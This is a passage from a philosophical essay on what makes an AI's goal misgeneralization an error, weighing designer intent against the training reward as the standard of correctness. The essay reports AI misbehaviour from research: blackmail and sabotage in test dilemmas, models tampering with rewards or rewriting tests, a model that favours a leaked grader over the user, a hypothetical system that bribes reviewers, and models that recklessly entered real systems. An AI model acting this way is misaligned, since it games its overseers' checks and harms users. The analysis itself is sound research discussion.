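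Tucker's account allows for error very simply. He does not explain where the norms come from, but invites readers to pick their favourite theory and says that any of the standard ones will do. He also assumes, for simplicity, that a device always does what its organization disposes it to do. Kripke would reject this assumption for a calculator that overheats, because the dispute is about what counts as part of its organization and what counts as interference. The assumption is much safer for a network running on working hardware.

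Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that Tucker and nearly everyone else have misdescribed these cases, which involve hardware faults or human mistakes but no errors in the computation itself. A gate that adds two input voltages, each 0 or 5, and gives a high output if the total is above 7 is an AND-gate, because only two high inputs reach that total. If age lowers the threshold to 3, one high input is enough, and the gate becomes an OR-gate. Dewhurst accepts that a component has malfunctioned but denies that the gate computes wrongly. On his view, a gate follows a rule just by responding as its physical structure makes it respond, and the aged gate does this as reliably as it did when new. If the fault lies in the machine's design, program or use, then the designer, programmer or user made the error.

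Tucker and Dewhurst disagree less than their titles suggest, and largely about words. Dewhurst accepts that a mismatch between what a device does and what it is supposed to do explains the cases people usually call miscomputations, but he wants to keep the word "computation" for what the device actually does. They agree that nothing inside the device makes its output wrong, which is the point that matters for a trained network.

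### A network with no fault and no bug

When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, its processors carried out the arithmetic as their makers intended, so there was no error of functioning. Nobody has traced the behaviour to a bug in the code, and other researchers reproduced it. The behaviour is not clearly an error of conclusion either, in the sense of a fault in the program's design, because nobody designed the rule the agent follows. People wrote the code for the network and the training procedure, and training set the parameters.

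Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin on the right in every training level to see what the agent would learn. Choosing such levels would be a design mistake, in a stretched sense of "design", for a company that wanted a coin-collecting agent. It was not a mistake in the design of their experiment, and they still reported that the agent had misgeneralized.

Burgess's relation describes the situation better. Suppose that *y* is the program consisting of the network's code and its learned parameters. The agent implements this program perfectly. If a stray electrical disturbance changed one parameter and happened to send the agent to the coin, that would be a malfunction. If *y* is instead "seek the coin", the agent fails to implement it, and repairing the disturbed parameter would make the agent worse. These verdicts are all true. The stored parameters are a good standard for judging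 the hardware, but not for judging goal misgeneralization, because an agent that misgeneralizes makes no error by that standard.

Dewhurst discusses a kind of case, taken from the philosopher Justin Garson, that is closer to goal misgeneralization than a broken gate is. Garson calls it a "developmental mismatch". A child grows up in an abusive home and becomes aggressive as a way of coping. Later, in a safer place, the same behaviour does harm, and a doctor diagnoses conduct disorder. Garson suggests that nothing in the child is malfunctioning, and that a working system is in the wrong environment. The CoinRun agent also behaves as it did in the setting that shaped it, and the outcome differs because the setting has changed. But we can call the child's behaviour maladaptive because we have some idea of what is good for a child, whereas running to the right is presumably neither good nor bad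 for the agent, only bad for somebody who wants the coin.

### A model without a functional specification

Buda and colleagues argue that the older categories fit learned models so badly because a learned model lacks a proper functional specification. Its specification is instead "the output of an algorithmic process". In conventional software, people decide what the system should do and then write code to do it. In machine learning, the model acquires its functionality when a computer runs the training engine, the program that carries out the training, on a training sample. They conclude that people should judge the whole system of sample, engine and model, rather than the learned model in isolation.

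On this scheme, a fault in the sample or the engine is an error of design in the whole system. Examples include inconsistent or incomplete data and a training loss that does not suit the network's outputs. Buda and colleagues add two kinds of error that earlier taxonomies left out. An error of prediction is a difference between the model's output and the true value. An error of justification occurs when the output is right for the wrong reasons. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs by the background of the picture, because the wolves in its training data often stood in snow.

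The CoinRun agent seems to fit this last category well. In training it reached the coin by a rule that has little to do with coins, so there was arguably something wrong with it before anyone moved the coin. This description is attractive because moving the coin did not change the agent. But an error of justification requires a standard just as much as an error of prediction does. Snow is a wrong reason only if the program is supposed to recognize the animal. If somebody wanted a detector of snowy backgrounds and used wolf pictures as a convenient source of examples, the same program would be right for the right reason.

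Learned models may also have a functional specification in some sense. Elsewhere in the same paper, Buda and colleagues describe the intended function of a face-recognition algorithm as its functional specification. Somebody could also write "collects the coin" on the first page of a design document for a CoinRun agent, but there would be no chain of steps from that sentence to the agent's parameters. A programmer can often say which requirement a line of code is there to meet, whereas nobody wrote the parameters to meet a requirement. This is an important fact about how models are made, but it does not by itself show that there is nothing a model should do.

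If we took the claim about specifications literally, a model could never go wrong, because whatever training produced would be the specification. Buda and colleagues avoid this result by appealing to the sample and the engine, but those help with new inputs only if they favour one rule over its rivals. The paper itself cites evidence against this remedy, the "Rashomon effect", in which many models perform equally well on a dataset but contradict one another about individual cases. The CoinRun training levels did not favour one rule either. If the standard is whatever the sample and the engine together yield, the agent met it. To find fault with the agent, we would have to identify something more specific in the training, such as the reward, and show that it applies to levels the agent never trained on.

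### Supplying the missing program

Anyone who says that the CoinRun agent misgeneralized has to fill in *y* with something that meets the extensionality condition and leaves room for error. It is easy to write rules that do both, such as "seek the coin" or "touch the left-hand wall and wait there." The agent implements neither rule, but nobody thinks it misgeneralized because it didn't wait at the left-hand wall. So a source of the standard must also connect this agent with one particular rule, in a way that makes departing from the rule a fault and not merely a difference.

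Tucker mentions that two people might intend the same device to compute different things, in which case it can miscompute relative to one intention and not the other. Buechner (2018) asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, but leaves the question open. If the people who trained an agent and the people who use it connect it with different rules, then "it misgeneralized," like "it is malfunctioning," is incomplete unless the speaker says which rule the agent broke.

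## Designer intent as the standard

One obvious way to supply the missing rule is to use the designers' purpose in building the agent. On this view, the "intended goal" in a claim of goal misgeneralization is literally the goal the designers intended. If the CoinRun agent's designers built it to collect coins, running past a coin is a fault, even in a level that did not exist when training ended. Failing to wait at the left-hand wall is not a fault, because nobody built the agent to wait there.

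An advantage of using designer intent as the standard is that it relies on ordinary facts about people, which we can often check by asking the designers or reading their plans. It also explains why engineers seldom worry about Kripke's argument that malfunction is relative to a program, since they usually know which program the designers had in mind.

### Purposes that makers give to things

Philosophers commonly define an artefact as an object made intentionally for a purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*. On some theories the purpose comes directly from the maker's state of mind. Karen Neander argued in 1991 that a bird's wing gets its function from a long history of natural selection, whereas a designer can give an artefact a function at once, by choosing it in the belief or hope that it will have a certain effect. Even someone who hammers in a nail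 with the heel of her shoe gives the heel a function.

Intentions are especially useful for explaining why a failed invention has a function. Suppose an inventor builds a completely new type of can opener and it cannot open cans. It has no successful ancestors and doesn't work, so neither its history nor its performance explains why its function is to open cans. Ruth Millikan's theory of function relies mainly on histories of selection, but in this case she derives the device's function from the inventor's intention. A network that misgeneralizes may be in a similar position, since it may never have pursued the intended goal anywhere.

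Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that a purpose in the designer's head can be a fact about the artefact. Nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions, but people in this world really are in debt. She holds that an artefact's function depends on minds in the same way, and that a malfunction is therefore as much a part of the world as the telephone that malfunctions. If she is right, the claim that an agent misgeneralized can be true even though nothing inside the agent makes it true.

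*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists rival accounts that appeal to users' practices, to the part a thing plays in a larger system, or to its history of selection and use. Beth Preston, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places at the opposite end of the debate from Neander, points out that intentions have a history too, because people form the intention to make plates only in a culture that already has plates. This seems true, but explaining where designers get their intentions does not show that the intentions are irrelevant.

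### Makers who do not know how the parts work

An engineer who designs a pump usually knows what each valve is for, but the parts of a neural network get their roles from training, and the engineers often do not know what those roles are. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman concludes that the components of such networks have no functions derived from intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman's reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

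The same paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals helped to provide it. The paper contends that forming the structures was therefore the minerals' function. A component of a network can similarly have a function through its contribution to what people want from the whole system. (The paper counts the purposes of deployers and users here as well as those of designers.)

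The reply is persuasive about concrete, but it does not identify a faulty component in CoinRun. Suppose one part of the network keeps the agent moving right. In training, this helped the agent collect coins, so on the paper's account, moving the agent right was that part's function. When researchers moved the coin, the part kept doing the same thing but was no longer useful, so there may be no component that failed.

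A claim of goal misgeneralization is about the whole agent, and designers can have a clear idea of what they want from the whole without knowing how any part works, as the Romans did. So the claim can still hold even if Hurshman is right about components.

Opacity is more of a problem for the theory of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that designers establish an artefact's function by working out a plan for using it, which they must be able to justify from knowledge of its physical capacities. People who train networks mostly have test results instead. If test results count as justification at all, they justify the plan mainly for conditions like those tested, so the intended function might not extend to the new settings where goal misgeneralization occurs. That would be odd, since a company could then narrow what its product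 is supposed to do by testing it less.

### Cases the designers did not consider

Designer intent easily allows for error, because creations often do not do what their designers want. Baker limits this standard to functions that are physically possible, so a perpetual motion machine does not malfunction when it stops. Shah and colleagues set a stricter limit by requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal.

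The extensionality condition is harder to meet, because designers think about only a few of the situations their system will encounter. This is often harmless, since a general intention can cover cases that nobody had in mind. Shah and colleagues gave the large language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every example contained exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to request. When the researchers then asked for 6 + 2, the model responded "What's 6?" The examples fit the rule "ask at least one question before answering", but the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once the values of all the variables were known. This instruction determined the correct response to 6 + 2, which the examples had left open.

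Other intentions do not settle every case. In the maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Imagine a designer who wanted an agent that reaches "the yellow line". Her wish does not determine whether colour or shape matters more, because the two went together in every case she had in mind. When she sees the agent go to the gem, she may say that she meant lines all along. That may be true, but she may also be deciding only then, in which case the agent broke no rule of hers when it moved.

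What the designer would have said if asked earlier does not settle what she intended. Appealing to it is the dispositional reply to Kripke with the designer in Jones's place, and it has the same faults. Her answer might have depended on whether the questioner mentioned colour or shape first. And if whatever she would have said counts as what she intended, she could never have been wrong about her own intention.

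Designers must also have intended the system to work in the new setting. On Baker's account, a failure counts as a malfunction only if a competent operator was trying to use the artefact in conditions for which it was designed. A car that will not start because it has no fuel is not malfunctioning. If the training levels define those conditions, the CoinRun agent was not designed for levels with the coin elsewhere, and by the same reasoning no failure under a distribution shift would be a malfunction. It seems better to ask where the designers wanted the agent to work. But then their intentions have to settle the range of conditions as well as the goal, and designers often leave the range vague.

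Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows that whether an agent's behavior counts as a failure can depend on what its designer wanted. The agent collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. A designer who wanted an agent for 25-step games would still have no reason to fault the first agent.

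Shah and colleagues deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so in one sense the agents did what the researchers hoped. The "intended goal" in such an experiment is one the researchers stipulated, much as the rules of a game stipulate what counts as winning. Stipulating a goal is enough to make the experiment clear, but a stipulated goal differs from the purpose a manufacturer gives a product.

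### InstructGPT and the problem of several intentions

Commercial systems have real purposes, but more people have a say in what those purposes are. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, an existing language model, on people's preferences between answers. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed tips. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the training data contained few harmful questions, so that "provide an informative answer" fit the data as well as the intended goal did.

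Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal for InstructGPT as giving informative answers only to harmless questions, "while perhaps declining to answer harmful questions". The "perhaps" is reasonable, since they were reconstructing another team's wishes, but it leaves open whether InstructGPT should have refused, warned the user or done something else. We can still be fairly confident that the answer it gave was wrong by this standard, even without knowing what it should have done instead.

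A more serious difficulty is that Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, told the people labelling its training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Shah and colleagues report this and admit that the labellers may therefore have preferred answers like the shoplifting tips. If so, the training feedback favoured the harmful answer, and the model's behaviour was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the labellers had disagreed about such questions, which would have made the rewards noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is still unclear.

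More facts about the rewards would help, but they would not settle which of several things to call the intended goal. "Be helpful, truthful, and harmless" does not rank its three parts, whereas the instruction to the labellers does. A company could also reasonably use one ranking to collect training data and another to evaluate the finished model. A model that followed the training ranking perfectly would then fail the evaluation. If the company wanted the evaluation ranking, the training feedback was faulty, but if it wanted the training ranking, the shoplifting tips may not have been a mistake. The case is goal misgeneralization only if harmlessness takes priority in the intended goal and the feedback reflected that priority.

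*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) generalizes the problem by noting that the training objective may differ from the deployment objective, which may in turn differ from what the institution wants and from what its users want. Even inside one company, the people who write the labelling instructions and the people who approve a release may want different things. Deferring to whoever has authority over the product would identify a single intention, but only by adding a rule about authority that is not part of what anybody intended the network to do.

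### The sceptic turns to the designer

These difficulties arise even if everybody's words have definite meanings, which Kripke's sceptic does not grant. Suppose "quoin" means the coin in any level that somebody on the design team has thought about, and the right-hand wall in every other level. Suppose also that the team has only thought about levels with the coin at the far right, and that its members have told each other they want an agent that "gets the coin". Everything they have pictured fits "get the quoin" equally well. If they meant "quoin" when they said "coin", an agent that ignores the coin in a new level and runs to the wall does exactly what they intended.

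The designers will say that they meant coins. The sceptic accepts that they would say so now, but asks what made it true before they were asked. Burgess describes the same step in Kripke's 1982 book. A person, unlike a calculator, can be asked whether he is multiplying or "nultiplying", and Burgess would answer that he is doing what he calls multiplying. The sceptic then asks what makes it true that he means multiplication by that word. So appealing to the designers turns a question about machines back into one about people, which is how Kripke first raised it.

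This problem differs from the one about the yellow line, where the designer had left something undecided and could have settled it by adding a sentence to her instructions. Here an added sentence would not settle the matter, because the sceptic can reinterpret it too.

A defender of designer intent can reply that we are entitled to take human meaning for granted when we judge machines. An architect can complain that a builder ignored her plans without first having a theory of meaning. If the sceptic is right that designers mean nothing definite by their words, the same is true of everyone. Boghossian argues that nobody can stably hold such a view, which gives us some reason to assume that designers mean something definite by "coin".

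The reply seems sound, but it implies that the network contributes nothing to the standard. A second team could want an agent that runs to the end of each level and use the coin only as a convenient marker. If identical training gave this team an agent with exactly the same parameters as the first, only the first agent would have misgeneralized, and inspecting the two agents would not reveal the difference.

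The reply also explains machines' errors in terms of human meaning, so anyone who accepts it cannot then use those errors to explain human meaning. This is a problem for the functionalists Kripke was attacking, but not for an engineer who only wants to know whether an agent went wrong.

Finally, taking meaning for granted does not make it more precise. "Coin" is clear enough for almost any game level anyone will build, but the intentions that matter most for advanced systems contain many words like "harmless," which are much less clear.

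The standard meets the normativity condition in a limited sense. Baker takes it as obvious that an artefact is supposed to carry out its intended function, and she admits that she has "no theory of normativity". Kripke's Jones ought to answer 125 because of her own intention, while the standard for the CoinRun agent comes from its designer's intention. That intention gives the designer a reason to retrain the agent. It is less clear that it gives anyone else a reason to want the agent to succeed, since people also design things to do harm.

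### Writing the intention down

Designers can write down in advance what they intend, so that they don't have to decide what they meant after a system surprises them. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. Such documents are public evidence of intent and give a team something to agree on.

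Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which model specs give poor guidance. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from four companies. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

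Different companies want different things, so disagreement among all twelve models does not by itself reveal a fault in any one document. Comparing the five OpenAI models is more useful, because OpenAI trained all of them to follow the Model Spec. Three language models read the whole Model Spec and decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% in a sample where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. They found, for example, that a model can violate a safety restriction by answering a question and violate the instruction to "assume best intentions" by refusing.

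If the document contains two conflicting rules and doesn't rank them, every possible answer is wrong, and it doesn't specify what would have been correct. A gap in the rules has the opposite effect, because it lets different answers pass. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some offered safer alternatives and others offered nothing. The judges passed them all. This is a defect only if OpenAI cared about the difference and did not write it down, since a designer may be content with any of several answers.

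The judges also disagreed with one another. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on roughly 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. The judges differed over whether omitting two well-established theories is compatible with factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than to oversights.

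These numbers do not measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that force a conflict. The study also cannot always distinguish a faulty document from a faulty model. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence of a tension in the document, but they also note that no topic is off limits under the Model Spec and that it includes a closely analogous example, about a tobacco company, in which the model should help. One could equally conclude that the document was clear and the models departed from it, and only on that interpretation would the refusal be a candidate for misgeneralization.

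*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when a document does not settle a case, annotators and training algorithms have considerable discretion over which outputs rank higher. If a company asks its annotators to use their judgement, their decisions plausibly become part of what it intends. But those decisions concern the answers the annotators saw, so they do not obviously help with the new cases for which people wanted a standard.

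### Giving reasons as well as cases

A designer can tell a model what to do in particular situations or explain why some actions are better than others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of test.

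The researchers first trained the model further on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts, with extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values when it explained its choice. They removed these instructions before training the model on the transcripts. This time the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind brought it to about 1%.

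In the most efficient dataset, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution. This dataset matched the best result with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of about 85 million. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on dilemmas the AI faced.

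Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. The results support this, but they also depended heavily on the quality of the explanation, or how closely it followed the constitution. To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misalignment was 19%, even though earlier instructions had encouraged answers that fit the constitution.

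The experiment measured which rule a model learns, whereas Kripke asked which rule is correct. The two questions are related because the 10,000 good examples were compatible with many ways of continuing, and the model often continued in a way its designers did not want. Reasons narrow down the possibilities for human readers too. If the designer in the maze example had written that she wanted the agent to reach lines because lines mark the exits, anyone could work out that the yellow gem was the wrong choice. A sceptic can reinterpret reasons like any other words, but people who take meaning for granted can use them to apply an intention to cases its author never considered.

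The procedure also relied on Claude to decide what the constitution, written by Anthropic's staff, required in each training example. The defence of designer intent rested on what humans meant. Here it also depends on a model's reading of a human document, which people can check only by forming their own view of what the document requires. Kutasov and colleagues formed such a view in one instance. They had also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, a network that scores answers during training, and this worked even worse than selecting for good behaviour. They suggest that the preference model was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas, so they were judging its scores by the behaviour they wanted.

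### The verdict of September 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that its models' conduct in four cybersecurity tests was misaligned. The models had entered real systems outside the tests after being falsely told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly.

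The standard here was presumably Anthropic's broader intention about how Claude should carry out any task, including what it should do when the evidence contradicts what somebody has told it. The assigned task alone cannot have been the standard, since Anthropic complained that the models pursued it too single-mindedly. Anthropic, as the designer, also judged whether the models' behavior matched its intent.

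Yet if people learned that Anthropic had wanted reckless models, most would keep the criticism and extend it to Anthropic. So the verdict probably also rests on the ordinary moral standard that breaking into strangers' computers is wrong whatever the designers wanted. The two standards agree in this case, so nobody had to choose between them.

Calling the conduct misaligned is also a weaker claim than calling it goal misgeneralization. To support the stronger claim, Anthropic would have to show that the training feedback was correct and that the models learned the wrong goal from it. That depends on what the training rewarded, so a statement of what the company wanted cannot establish it.

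## The training loss and the reward function as the standard

Whether training feedback was correct depends partly on what the training rewarded. Perhaps the reward can be the whole standard of correctness, without any reference to what the designers wanted. On this view, which is close to Langosco and colleagues' definition, the CoinRun agent went wrong simply because it earned too little reward in the new levels. A scoring rule also has advantages over an intention, because engineers write it down before training starts and a computer can apply it without interpreting words like "harmless".

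### Recorded scores and reward code

In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input $x_i$ with a target output $y_i$. The training loss over *n* examples is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

As before, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters θ. The rule ℓ penalizes the network's output according to how far it is from the target.

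People use "the loss" to mean two things. One is the finite list of scores that the computer recorded. The other is the rule ℓ, or the reward code in reinforcement learning, which an engineer can often run on further cases.

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and never dies on the way. At 10 points a coin, a policy of seeking the coin and a policy of running right both earn 10,000 points. The two policies score the same on every level, so no way of adding or weighting the scores could favour either one.

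An engineer now moves the coin in 1,000 new levels and runs the same code. If the policy of running right hits the coin by accident in 550 of them, it earns 5,500 points, while coin-seeking earns 10,000. So the code ranks coin-seeking higher, even though the two policies can't be ranked from the recorded scores.

But different code could have produced the same training scores. For example, a rule could give 10 points and end the episode when the player reaches the last square before the right-hand wall. The coin was always on that square in training, so this rule would have given 10 points wherever the coin rule did. With the same random numbers, training would have produced an agent with identical parameters. On the new levels, however, running right is the best strategy under the wall rule. So the part of the coin rule that makes the agent's behavior on those levels a mistake had no effect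 on its training.

Someone can reply that the engineers actually ran the coin rule, and that this rule would have scored the agent on the new levels if training had included them. This is a fact about the training set-up, and it allows for error because the agent's moves can differ from the ones the code would reward. The reply resembles the dispositional reply to Kripke, with the code's dispositions in place of Jones's.

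Like Jones's dispositions, though, the code's dispositions can include mistakes. Suppose the engineers number their levels and train on the first 100,000, but a programming error makes the code reward reaching the wall instead of the coin in every later level. Nobody notices, because training never reaches those levels. Judged by this code, an agent that runs to the right in the later levels generalizes perfectly. The engineers would surely reject that verdict, correct the code and score the agent again, because they meant the code to reward reaching the coin.

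Correct code may also not specify how to add up the scores. In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test. As it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Suppose a greedy agent chops ten trees in ten steps and then finds hardly any, while a sustainable one chops a tree every four steps. The greedy agent leads by 10 to 2 after ten steps but trails by roughly 10 to 25 after a hundred. Both results follow from the rule "one point per tree", so someone has to decide how long a period matters before calling the greedy agent's policy a failure.

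### Rules that need a target or a rater

The CoinRun code can score a new level because it needs only the state of the game, which includes the positions of the player and the coin. Other scoring rules need something that exists only for the training examples.

In a language model's basic training, for example, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.69, and one of 1% gives about 4.6. If the author misspelled the word, the misspelling is the target. When a user asks the finished model a question that nobody has asked before, the rule for calculating the penalty is just as exact, but there is no actual next word to put into it. Someone could write an answer to serve as the target, but another writer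 would produce a different one, and the same output would then receive a different penalty.

Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, contrasts this notion of error with an older one from astronomy. Astronomers measured the distance between known observations and an unknown true value, whereas machine learning starts from known pairs of inputs and outputs. A planet has a position whether or not anybody observes it. Some machine-learning tasks also have a true answer that nobody needs to have recorded, such as whether an unlabelled photograph shows a wolf or a dog. But if a text hasn't been written, it has no true next word.

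Human ratings raise a related problem, because the score depends on who gives it and under what conditions. Shah and colleagues imagine a company's AI system that writes changes to software. Programmers compare pairs of proposed changes, and a person merges good ones by clicking a button. The company uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which change people would prefer, and then trains the system on the reward model's scores. The system learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button. Eventually it steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click, whatever its changes contain. Shah and colleagues think events are unlikely to unfold exactly like this, but offer the story as a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

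Honest programmers would presumably reject the system's changes, but bribed ones would approve them, so the ratings count against the system only if the right people give them. It is sensible to prefer the honest programmers, but that is because the company wanted working software and their approval was a sign of it. The reward model can score any change without a human rater, but it is itself a trained network that extends a finite set of human comparisons to new cases. It can misgeneralize too, so there must also be a standard for whether its scores are correct.

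Even a rule that needs no target or rater can fail to distinguish between the options in a new setting. In the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, a rule that rewards only a yellow line gives no reward for either object. Extending a reward function beyond the conditions it was written for is therefore questionable, even when the code runs without errors.

### An agent that could see its reward

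In one of Shah and colleagues' cases, the reward code kept running in the new setting and the agent could see the result. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional simulated world, in an order drawn at random for each episode. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for a wrong one. During training, the world sometimes contained an expert bot that took the right route and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order afterwards.

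The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong route. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and did far worse than moving at random, which would usually score 0 or 1, but it still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as misgeneralization but not as *goal* misgeneralization. Unlike many of their examples, the anti-expert example arose in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

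The agent's inputs included its past reward, so Shah and colleagues think it could in principle have realized that it was visiting the wrong spheres, stopped following the bot and explored. This is the strongest case for treating the reward as a standard, because the agent received the reward while it could still change course.

But a displayed penalty is one more input, and the agent needs a rule for responding to it. An agent that follows an expert presumably sees few penalties, so training may have done little to distinguish between "follow the partner" and "follow the partner until the score drops". In training, a penalty also led the computer to change the parameters so that similar moves became less likely, whereas in the test it changed only what the agent saw.

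Training also scored the agent on how well it predicted its partner's position relative to its own. An agent that stays close to the anti-expert may do perfectly well on that score. People who say it should have left the anti-expert treat the points for spheres as the goal and the prediction score as a training aid. They are surely right, but training improved both scores. The points for spheres are the goal because of the purpose for which the researchers included them.

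### Ten examples without a loss

When Gopher responded to 6 + 2 by asking "What's 6?", there was no relevant training score. The ten worked examples were part of its prompt, and processing a prompt does not change a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues' definition relies on the scoring function *s*, and they say in a footnote that the data it evaluates are the inputs "over which losses and gradients are calculated". Gradients determine how to adjust the parameters. Nobody calculated losses or gradients for the ten examples, so by that footnote they were not training data.

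Gopher had been trained earlier to predict the next word in existing texts. But that loss can be computed only against an actual continuation, and nobody had written one for this dialogue. A writer who copied the pattern of the ten examples might well have put a question next.

Someone could write a scoring function afterwards, for example one that deducts a point for each unnecessary question. Gopher would score well on expressions with one or three unknowns, which it generally handled correctly, and badly on those with none. But anyone who writes this function has already judged that "What's 6?" was unnecessary. The instruction in the prompt and ordinary knowledge of what 6 means are both good grounds for that judgement. The scoring function would record the judgement without adding support for it.

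### When the reward itself is wrong

Engineers often find and repair faulty rewards, so the reward is not the final standard. If it were, reward misspecification could not be a mistake, because there would be nothing further to check the reward against. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes that let a language model, for example, tamper with its reward or evaluate its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. Judged by the rewards alone, they learned to play very well, because the loopholes were part of the rules.

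The history of the term "loss" also counts against treating the training loss as the final standard. Campolo traces the term's statistical use to Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1939 that in industrial production people can often express the importance of an error in money. A factory loses that money whether or not a statistician has the right formula for it. A loss function understood this way represents costs that somebody bears, and it can represent them inaccurately.

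Someone who defends the reward as the standard might therefore judge the reward by the designers' wishes and the model by the reward. On this view, if a model exploits a loophole in the reward, the designers have made a mistake but the model has not. This also keeps reward misspecification separate from goal misgeneralization.

The proposal has strange results when a fault in the reward appears only after training. Suppose engineers reward a coding model for every test its program passes. During training the tests are locked, so the only way to pass them is to write a working program. In a new setting, someone leaves the tests unlocked. One model rewrites the tests and receives full reward. Another, equally capable model leaves the tests alone, reports that it could not solve the problem, and receives no reward.

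If the reward is the standard, the honest model is the one that went wrong, even though its designers would be delighted with it. It also seems to meet Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, since it earns little reward in the new setting while competently pursuing something else. To avoid this result, a defender of the standard has to require that the reward be correct in the new setting as well as in training, and "correct" can then only mean that the reward matches what somebody wanted.

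The reward also fails the normativity condition for a simpler reason. Training lowers a loss and raises a reward because people set it up that way, and they could reverse the sign and train the same network to do as badly as possible. The code determines how many points a move would earn, but it does not show why the network ought to earn them.

### Models that side with the grader

Evidence from language models suggests that what is rewarded can differ in practice from what the designers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper compares the problem to CoinRun, because a reward-seeking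 model can also produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) is a shorter account of a study of checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number, and answered 4.

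A single case like this is weak evidence, and a model may also suspect that a grader mentioned in its prompt is a test. So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and company memos, that described a fictional grader and a fictional rival authority with opposite preferences. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If *G* is the grader, *D* the rival authority and *f* some feature of the output, their basic measure is

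$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ wants not-}f) - \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants not-}f,\ D \text{ wants } f)$$

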